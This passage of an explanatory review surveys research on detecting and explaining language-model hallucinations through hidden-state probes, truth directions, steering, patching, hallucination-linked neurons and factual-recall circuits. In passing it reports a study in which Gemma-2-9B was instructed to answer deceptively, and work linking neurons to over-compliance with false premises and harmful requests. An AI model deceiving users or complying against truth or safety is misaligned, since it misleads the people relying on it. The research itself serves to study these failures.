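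Training a model to refuse questions had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so the training hadn't taught it to tell these two groups apart. When they trained another copy on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

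The hidden states suggest why. In layer 25, the last-token states for unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, presumably because they contained little beyond the wording of the prompt. The average was about 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers, since each state contained a lot of information about a particular person. The model could therefore learn a common pattern from the unassociated errors during refusal training, but not from the associated ones.

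### How much the sorting rule explains

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. Their comparison would show that the probe in the earlier example detects familiarity. The drop from 0.93 to 0.69 is good evidence that most of an ordinary probe's accuracy on such questions comes from detecting recall.

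Part of the contrast follows from how the categories are defined, though. An error counts as unassociated because the person's name had little effect on it, so any detector that can measure the name's effect will do well on those errors. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their attention results partly follow from this sorting. They treat interventions on the hidden states at the name as independent confirmation, but those states can affect the next token only through the same attention they blocked to do the sorting.

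The remaining 0.69 is clearly above chance, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.72. It would be natural to take it as a weak signal of truth, but the threshold could produce a similar number by itself. Associated errors all have an above-average divergence, whereas correct answers fall on both sides of the average. Suppose half of the correct answers are above it, and the associated errors are distributed like that half. An associated error then always has a higher divergence than a correct answer from the lower half, and has a higher one half the time against the upper half. A detector that measured nothing except reliance on the name would have an AUROC of

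$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

The detector based on attention to the name scored only 0.58, which suggests that reliance doesn't account for all of the 0.69. Pairing each associated error with a correct answer of equal divergence would be a better test.

The 0.69 could also be too low. The probe read only the final layer, at the end of the prompt, while Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the tokens of the answer. The prompts were short completions about people's families and birthdays, and neither model had been trained as a chat assistant. In Wang's experiments on company filings, probes scored 0.70 to 0.77 on errors that the model repeated every time, a group that probably overlaps with associated errors. The evidence supports the conclusion that probes mostly track recall on short factual questions, but it doesn't rule out that they also track truth.

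### Detecting errors in another model's text

Another way to find out what a probe detects is to give it the hidden states of a separate language model, called an observer, instead of those of the model that wrote the text. The observer reads the finished text, and the probe uses the observer's states to judge whether that text is a hallucination.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave observer models a source text followed by a sentence that either agreed with it or didn't. A linear probe read the model's hidden state at the final full stop to flag hallucinations. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught, was 0.99 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on summaries of BBC articles. It was 0.75 on ContraTales, a set of short stories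 whose last sentence may contradict an earlier fact, for example by saying that a bald man went for a haircut. Using word overlap with the story instead of the probe gave 0.66 on ContraTales.

Most of these hallucinations were artificial. A GPT-4.1 model wrote both the faithful and the unfaithful news sentences and was told to make up a detail in the unfaithful ones. O'Neill and colleagues accept that this may have left patterns the probe could use. When they also ran the probe on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages it rated least like hallucinations were full of repeated phrases. A faithful summary repeats a lot of its source, so the probe may partly measure repetition.

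Real errors provide a better test. In *Grounding Probes*, published in October 2026, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski used RAGTruth's human-labelled responses, which came from six models, including GPT-4. They averaged an observer model's hidden states over all the tokens of each response, at a layer near the middle of the network, and trained a linear probe on 15,090 responses. On 2,700 test responses, the probe's AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the observer. The smallest observer had 3 billion parameters. Leaving one of the six models' responses out of the training data changed the results by no more than about 0.02.

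Pooling responses from the six writer models raises these scores. GPT-4's responses contained hallucinations 9.3% of the time and Mistral-7B's 55.8%, so a probe scores somewhat better just by recognising which model wrote a response. When AUROC is calculated for each writer separately and then averaged, the best observer's score falls from 0.894 to 0.857. Response length alone scored 0.664, but the probe still scored 0.881 when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length.

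Observer probes are evidence against a popular interpretation of hallucination probes, that the writer "knows" it is making something up and the probe reads this knowledge. An observer has no record of how the writer produced the text, so its probe can use only information from the text, the source and the observer's own training. The writer also processes its own words as it generates them, so a probe on its hidden states could be using the same information as a probe on the observer's.

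This doesn't prove that writers lack private information about their errors. When a response should follow a document, the text contains nearly everything needed to judge it, so an observer is at little disadvantage. The observer has a harder time with questions answered from memory, because it may not know the fact. Rathmayr and colleagues also didn't probe the writers' own states, so their results can't show whether probing those states would have worked better.

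Three other studies did compare a model's own states with another's. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes for five models on text written by each of them. Scores on other models' text were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of scores on a model's own text, and the paper concludes that the probes mostly capture features of factuality shared across models. In Gupta and Buscaldi's small test, the simplest classifier worked better with the states of the model that wrote the text, while the best classifier worked better with the observing model's states.

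The clearest private signal Ashuach and colleagues found was the small advantage on factual questions where two models disagreed about the answer. It was close to zero in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there, which fits the idea that it comes from a model's own recall of facts. When they reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a large part of their accuracy on factual questions, so a probe can apparently achieve much of its accuracy by recognising what a question is about.

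### The conflicting results on RAGTruth

An AUROC of 0.88 on RAGTruth seems to contradict the large comparison of 22 detectors with a text-only control. There, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, concluded that no method did better than about 0.57 on the same benchmark. Rathmayr and colleagues' own variations go a long way towards explaining the difference:

| What the probe reads | Training responses | AUROC, across four observers |
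|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt, before the response | 5,000, cross-validated | 0.52 |
| Second-last token of the response | 5,000, cross-validated | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Average over the response, final layer | 5,000, cross-validated | 0.67 to 0.74 |
| Average over the response, middle layer | 5,000, cross-validated | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| The same, reduced to 512 dimensions | 15,090, separate test set | 0.88 to 0.89 |

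A probe given only the prompt is close to guessing, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes should have scored near chance if they were not given the responses. If they were given the responses, they had very few to learn from. The RAGTruth sample contained 500 items, 400 of them for training, and one of the probes used 49,164 numbers per response. Even with 15,090 responses, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes memorised the training data unless their flexibility was limited. The largest observer's unrestricted probe scored 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on the test data.

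With only 100 test items, a detector that guesses will usually have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62, so the scores of 0.43 to 0.57 are not a useful way to rank the methods. But a probe with a true AUROC of 0.88 would almost never score 0.47 by chance. The gap must come from how the two groups set up their experiments, and the October study is the better guide to whether hidden states can reveal unsupported claims in RAGTruth.

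The probe may not detect whether a claim is supported in general. LettuceDetect, a smaller network trained directly on RAGTruth's text and labels, reached 0.864, only 0.03 below the best observer. When Rathmayr and colleagues applied their probes to HaluEval without retraining, AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, where text comparison alone nearly solves the task, but 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth also includes summaries, so the weak result on HaluEval's summaries suggests that the probe learned something specific to its training data.

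### Evidence for a general truth direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Marks and Tegmark, is the best-known case for a general signal. They recorded hidden states while models read simple true and false statements, and concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of such statements linearly. The truth directions they found on one topic or sentence structure carried over to others. This transfer is hard to explain if each probe has only learned a quirk of its own dataset, such as which cities are famous.

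In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why training on next-token prediction would produce such a direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. A model predicts such text better if it represents whether the earlier statements were true. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. The paper reports a similar pattern in pretrained models.

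In later tests, the direction depended heavily on the layer where researchers looked for it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". By layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this type. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, meaning that in almost every pair of a true and a false statement, they scored the false one higher. They were probably detecting whether the city and the country go together, as "Paris" and "France" do whether or not the sentence contains "not".

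In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that handled negation well. Poulis and colleagues explain the change with two directions that Bürger and colleagues identified in 2024. One follows truth regardless of negation, and the other flips when a sentence is negated. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. A study that probes only one layer could therefore find either a general truth direction or a failure to generalise, depending on the layer.

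Whether the signal tracks truth also depends on the language model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests whether failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe, using models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. Poulis and colleagues report that the paper's truth directions generalised well across logical changes to a statement but less well to harder question sets such as TriviaQA. In their own experiments, the signal appeared later in the network for arithmetic and for counting how many listed cities are in a country, and it became unreliable when judging a statement required several intermediate results. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction.

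The evidence for a shared direction is fairly strong for simple factual statements in the middle and later layers, and weak elsewhere. It also comes from text that researchers supplied. If a truth direction develops as Ravfogel and colleagues describe, it reflects whether a statement matches what the network has memorised. A model that had absorbed a strong link between Obama and Chicago might then represent the false claim that he was born there as true. A general truth direction is therefore compatible with the poor results on associated hallucinations.

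### The answer's correctness and the model's verdict

A signal that transfers between subjects could also be the model's own verdict on an answer, which usually agrees with the facts. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors eight times each. For questions with both correct and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed the answer was correct. Only confident verdicts counted, and the hidden states came from the end of the answer, before that prompt. This gives four groups:

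| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

For example, a model that gives 14 × 14 as 197 and then accepts it belongs in group C. If $\mu_A$ is the average hidden state in group A, and so on, Lu's directions for correctness and for the verdict are

$$w_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)}{2}, \qquad w_{\text{verdict}} = \frac{(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)}{2}$$

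They add up to $\mu_A - \mu_D$, the difference between correct answers that the model accepts and wrong ones that it rejects. A probe trained mostly on those two groups can't separate correctness from the model's verdict. Comparing groups B and C can, because a direction for correctness should score B higher than C, and a direction for the verdict should do the reverse.

Lu fitted the directions on maths and tested them on films, and the other way round. As expected, the verdict direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model accepted above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93 across all eight tests. The correctness direction should have ranked the correct answers higher, but it scored only 0.17 to 0.44, so it also tended to favour the accepted wrong answers. The plain difference between correct and wrong answers, calculated without the verdicts, also ranked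 them the wrong way round in all eight tests. These comparisons used a correct and a wrong answer to each question, so familiarity with the subject can't be the whole explanation.

A probe that follows the model's verdict can still be right about most answers, and the hard cases are those where the verdict conflicts with the facts. Lu's directions are also simple differences between averages, so a classifier trained for one task might detect correctness where they don't. But the result undermines the inference that a direction tracks truth if it transfers between tasks. A direction can work on maths, films and general-knowledge tests because the model represents its verdict similarly in all of them.

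### Hidden knowledge

The hidden-knowledge experiment by Gekhman and colleagues is the strongest evidence that hidden states contain more than recall or the verdict. It compared answers to the same question, so a probe that only measured familiarity with the subject would have ranked them at random. The probe also outperformed the model's probability for "True", which is a form of verdict.

The probe sometimes ranked first a correct answer that the model never gave. Some of these cases could be luck, since even a random ranking sometimes does this, especially when there are few wrong answers. But the probe's overall lead is hard to dismiss, even allowing for its training on labelled answers. Neither Cheang and colleagues' results nor Lu's rule out hidden knowledge. Cheang and colleagues probed a state that came before any answer, so their probe never compared candidate answers such as "Honolulu"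 and "Chicago".

Ranking answers to one question is also easier than judging a single answer. Suppose a probe scores the correct and wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.8 for one question, and at 0.4 and 0.3 for another. It ranks the correct answer higher both times, but no threshold would accept both correct answers and reject both wrong ones, because the wrong answer to the first question scores higher than the correct answer to the second. A model could therefore hold information that favours Honolulu over Chicago, while a probe given only "Chicago" still fails to flag it as wrong.

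## Intervention experiments: whether the model uses what the probe reads

The numbers a probe reads may have no effect on what the model writes, whether the probe tracks truth, recall or the model's own verdict. To test this, researchers change the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, let the model continue, and see whether its output changes. Most of these experiments find that a probe's direction influences the output less than the probe's accuracy would suggest. When the output does change, the change often has little to do with truth.

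### Removing, adding and swapping

Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 that points along the probe's weights. The product $v \cdot h$ measures how far a hidden state extends in that direction. To remove the direction, researchers subtract exactly that much of it:

$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

In the earlier toy example, the probe's weights were $(1.0, -0.5, 2.0)$ and the state after "Sydney" was $(0.9, -0.2, 0.8)$. Removing the direction changes the state to about $(0.40, 0.05, -0.19)$, whose weighted sum is 0. The weighted sum after "Canberra" also becomes 0, so the probe now gives both answers the same score, 0.27. The part of each state at right angles to $v$ doesn't change. The same operation can remove several directions at once. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses it to test how a model distinguishes "does A cause B?" from "does B cause A?".

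If removing a direction makes the model do worse at a task, the model was relying on something along that direction. If performance doesn't change, the model may not use the direction, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the network.

Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction instead:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the state towards the side that the probe classifies as hallucination, and a negative one pushes it away. If the output changes, the direction can influence the model, but it may not normally do so, because a large $\alpha$ can produce states that no real prompt would.

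Patching swaps a state between two runs. In an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the output of one component, such as an attention head. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" but replace that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" and not "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. A narrower version swaps only the position along one direction. If $h_A$ is the state from the Eiffel Tower run and $h_B$ the state from the Colosseum run, then

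$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Patching uses values the model actually computed, so it avoids an arbitrary choice of intervention strength, but it may still combine values that never occur together.

All three methods need a comparison with equally large changes in random directions, because any damage to a hidden state can alter the output. Unlike these methods, Lee and colleagues' removal of the mean-shift direction tested whether a classifier could still detect hallucinations, not whether the model behaved differently.

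### Information that a model encodes but hardly uses

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed early on that a property can be easy to decode but make little difference to the model's predictions. The researchers removed grammatical properties from BERT's last hidden states and measured how well the model could still predict words.

One projection rarely removes a property completely, because a new probe can often find it along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

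| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

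Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing the part of speech hurt prediction far more than the random control did. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal hurt prediction, though six is a small sample.

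The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT's hidden states have only 768 numbers and removing any 738 directions ruins them. The result for phrases also depends on the task. BERT could see the words it was predicting, so it mostly had to reproduce them. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, BERT's accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing phrase boundaries lowered it by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to infer a word from its context. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information, which a test on the last layer would miss.

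### Truth directions and the answers models give

Ghosh (2026) applied the same reasoning to truth probes in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a November post on the forum LessWrong. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500 and judge false claims that people believed at the time. The models called 3% to 6% of these claims true without the persona and 41% to 89% true with it. The truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true" with the persona.

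Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the model's answers by only 0% to 13%. If the persona changed the answers by changing what the model represents as true, removing these directions should have undone most of the effect. For a persona that raises the share of claims called true from 5% to 65%, even a 13% reduction would leave the share at about 57%.

Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the model's answers at 0.82 to 0.94, so it would seem to predict them very well, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Results were similar when models wrote whole sentences.

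This is a forum report, and Ghosh is more confident about the effect than about its cause. The tests cover only linear probes, and a projection removes only what those probes read, so the models could represent the persona's view of the truth in some other form and use that. The experiment also concerns role-play that a user requested, which is different from hallucination. Still, it is good evidence that a probe can correlate very highly with a model's answers while having little causal connection to them.

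Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied which parts of a truth direction affect the answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and had it judge factual statements as true or false. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, rewrote each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a set of 16,384. The researchers ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

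Removing features that ranked near the top for influence on both the probe and the answer flipped 13% of the model's answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Part of this gap is expected, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also shrank when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did. A large change in a probe's score can therefore come with only a small change in the model's answers.

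The flips also went mostly one way. Removing 16 shared features changed the answers to 86 of 800 statements from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy started at 40% because the model had been instructed to deceive. The intervention did not raise it, so the model said "False" more often without becoming more truthful.

### Steering that works through a side effect

If a probe's direction controlled hallucination, steering the model away from it should correct some errors. Roy, Misra and colleagues (*Detection Without Correction*, 2026) tried this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They computed the direction from the difference between the average states for wrong and right answers to TriviaQA questions. They added it at one layer, just before the answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the 42 combinations of model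 and strength corrected any wrong answers.

Roy and colleagues say that either the direction doesn't cause hallucinations or their intervention was too narrow, and that their data can't settle which. The test was also very demanding, because steering can't supply a fact that a model never learned, and the smallest models answered only 10% to 13% of the questions correctly without steering. Even for facts the model has learned, the same push would have to turn "Sydney" into "Canberra" on one question and "Chicago" into "Honolulu" on another. A direction that made the model answer "I don't know" would be useful, but it would count as a failure in this test. It is also odd that steering corrected no answers at all. Any disturbance strong enough to change many answers would probably correct a few by luck, so the steering may have had little effect of any kind.

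In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report that steering large models along the directions found by truth probes reliably changes their behaviour. They take this as evidence that the representations meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. The two results are compatible because changing a model's behaviour is much easier than correcting its mistakes.

Steering has reduced hallucinations in other experiments, but partly by changing something else. O'Neill and colleagues added their probe's direction to Gemma-2-2B once, at the start of each news summary. A GPT-4.1 judge checked the summaries for hallucinations, and a text comparison measured repetition:

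| Steering | Hallucination rate | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards hallucination | 0.86 | below 0.05 |
| Strongest push away from it | 0.35 | 0.84 |

They interpret this as causal control over hallucination. But a repetitive summary makes few new claims, so it has fewer chances to include a false one. The steering direction may therefore partly control repetition and reduce hallucinations as a by-product. A similar probe, trained on the larger Gemma-2-9B, gave its lowest scores to repetitive text, which fits this explanation but doesn't test the direction used for steering.

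A similar problem occurs in models that answer questions about images, where a hallucination means reporting an object that isn't in the picture. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), strong steering away from a probe's hallucination direction reduced the hallucination rate to 6.0% on validation data. But on test data, the share of real objects that the model recognised fell from 0.92 to 0.73, because the model had become biased towards answering "no". That bias reduces hallucinations without making the model better at recognising what is in the picture.

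### Neurons that predict hallucination

A probe's direction usually combines thousands of numbers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a much smaller set of neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron in these blocks responds to one learned pattern and adds a vector to the block's output when that pattern matches. The researchers measured a neuron's contribution to the answer as the size of the vector it added divided by the size of the block's whole output.

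They then trained a logistic regression on these contributions to predict hallucinations on TriviaQA. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, set most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons", short for hallucination-associated neurons.

In each of six models, the classifier needed fewer than 0.1% of the model's neurons. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was between 70% and 84%, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The classifiers were also 66% to 76% accurate on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, four of the six scored above 86%, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43%, lower than the classifier that used random neurons from the same model.

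To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted a false premise (such as the idea that cats have feathers), followed misleading information in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when a user objected, or helped with a harmful request. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose, although some models' rates fell at certain factors. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety, which would explain why a model invents an answer when the user expects one.

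This study goes further towards an explanation than most detection studies, because it proposes what the signal is and tests that proposal on other behaviour. But all four tests measure compliance, so they don't establish that the neurons caused the wrong trivia answers that the researchers used to find them.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues re-examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026). They used Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Detection still worked. With at most nine of 348,160 neurons, their probes for Gemma had AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on a set of web search questions.

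The intervention had much smaller effects. Switching off the nine TriviaQA neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop is specific to the chosen neurons. Cavus and colleagues take the drop as support for the original causal claim because it was statistically significant. But anyone hoping to reduce hallucinations would want accuracy to rise. Still, the result doesn't clearly contradict the over-compliance account, because a less compliant model might refuse more questions, and their judging rule counts a refusal as wrong.

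Their most important finding is that the chosen neurons are not unique. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma on the three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the method left out. The L1 penalty makes an arbitrary choice between correlated neurons likely. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all make the same predictions, and their absolute values sum to 1 in each case, so the penalty does not favor any of them. If the activations are only nearly the same, small chance differences in the training data determine which neuron the probe keeps. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is 1 for each of the first two options and 0.5 for the third, so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

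The selection was unstable. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the average overlap between two selections ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets. At most a quarter of the selected neurons, and sometimes none, were also among the top neurons under an L2 penalty. A small common core may still exist, because one neuron in layer 16 appeared in selections for different datasets and for both models. But no neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's selections. If many neurons carry nearly the same signal, the effect of switching off nine of them may understate how much the signal matters.

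### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Patching can mislead even if the output changes exactly as predicted. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input $x$, it computes three hidden values and then an output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first value, $h_1$, never reaches the output. The second, $h_2$, could affect the output but is always 0, so the input affects the output only through $h_3$. An input of 1 gives the hidden values $(1, 0, 1)$ and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives $(5, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5.

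Patching from the second run into the first along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines $h_1$ and $h_2$, adds $(2, 2, 0)$, because the two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction. The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, just as if the input had been 5. The output changes because the patch uses the difference between the runs in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, to switch on $h_2$, which is otherwise never active. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway. It makes the direction falsely appear to carry the input to the output.

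They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In the prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". They measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" disappeared when they patched in states from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. Patching one whole feed-forward layer strengthened the preference by 8%, but patching a single direction within that layer removed 46.7% of it.

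A part of a layer having a far larger effect than the whole is a warning sign. When Makelov and colleagues took out the component of the direction that could not reach the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. They ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, and its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so that direction probably does carry information the model uses. (A value above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer "John".)

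The misleading direction came from an automated search for the direction that would change the output most. Ordinary hallucination probes aren't trained that way, and most read the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. They also link the problem to editing a model's weights to change a fact. Such an edit can succeed even if the edited layer didn't store the fact, so its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

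Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad and would reject some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network partly supports the objection to the definition because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, describing its three values in rotated coordinates would make the "illusory" direction the genuine one. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where part of the direction provably can't affect the layer's output.

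### Causal features as predictors of errors

If interventions identify the states that matter for an answer, those states should also help predict when the answer will be wrong, especially on unfamiliar data, where ordinary probes often fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

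They started with tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the mechanism behind correct answers. In one, PriceTag, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two limits. The mechanism checks whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one, then combines the two results. Patching experiments had located the parts of the residual stream that encode these intermediate results.

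Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses patching to predict whether the model's answer is correct. For a new question, it takes the part of the state that should encode an intermediate result and patches it into the model's runs on several questions that the model answered correctly. If the patched runs give the answers expected from the mechanism, the model has probably computed that result properly, and the method predicts a correct answer. Otherwise, it predicts an error.

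Huang and colleagues then changed the questions in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as by using a different currency sign or language. The table gives AUROCs for some of these tests. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, "facts" is a set of factual questions called RAVEL, and "exams" is the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| Change to the questions | Best confidence score | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Probe on causal states | Counterfactual simulation |
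|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Names: different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Facts: different language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Facts: different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Exams: added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The ordinary probe had scored 0.955 on the original price questions, so changing the currency removed most of its advantage over guessing. Counterfactual simulation gave the best result in eight of the ten tests with changed questions, and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

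The improvement comes partly from reading states that the model uses, but much of it comes from running new interventions for every question. The third and fourth columns isolate the first effect by comparing the same kind of probe on different states. Over all ten tests, the probe on causal states averages about 0.78 and the probe on the last token about 0.71. The interventions require several extra runs of the model, which gives up some of the speed that makes probes attractive. The 0.86 for prices also depends on a rule for recognising the answer in the model's output. A simpler version that scored only the first few tokens got 0.62, no better than the ordinary probe.

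The method needs a known mechanism, which seriously limits its use for detecting hallucinations. It did best on tasks with clear rules. On unchanged exam questions, which share little except their multiple-choice format, it did no better than confidence scores. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little anyone knows about the mechanism. Free-form questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" raise the same difficulty.

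Some states in early layers had large causal effects on the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. An example would be the information that a question is about Australia.

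## Circuit studies: how a hallucination is produced

Counterfactual simulation predicts errors well only when researchers already know the steps behind a correct answer. Circuit studies try to find those steps. A circuit is a small set of components, such as attention heads, feed-forward blocks or learned features, that interventions have shown to carry out a behaviour. Ideally, a circuit study of hallucination would trace each step from the prompt to the false answer and test it by experiment. Existing studies cover parts of that path. Most address why a model answers when it should decline, and explain little about why it gives a particular wrong answer.

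### Factual recall in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words had its effect in earlier layers, where it cut the probability by 35% to 45%. The last token therefore seems to pick up the relation ("is owned by") first and information about the subject afterwards.

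They then looked at what the subject's hidden state contains by the time attention reads it. They multiplied the state at the subject's last token by the matrix the model uses for its final prediction, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the listed tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off a run of early feed-forward blocks reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

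Geva and colleagues combine these results into a three-step account of how a model recalls a fact. First, early feed-forward blocks add many associated facts to the subject's last token. Second, attention carries the relation to the end of the sentence. Third, attention heads there use the relation to pick out the matching attribute. In 68.2% of the sentences tested on GPT-2, the eventual answer was the top-scoring token in the vector that attention added to the sentence's last token in at least one layer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so these heads do more than copy whatever is most prominent there.

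In the remaining sentences, nearly a third of the total, attention never produced the answer in this way. In some of them, a feed-forward block produced it instead. The roles of attention and feed-forward blocks also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward blocks play a key role in GPT-type models, but finds that models in the Qwen family hold factual associations more in attention.

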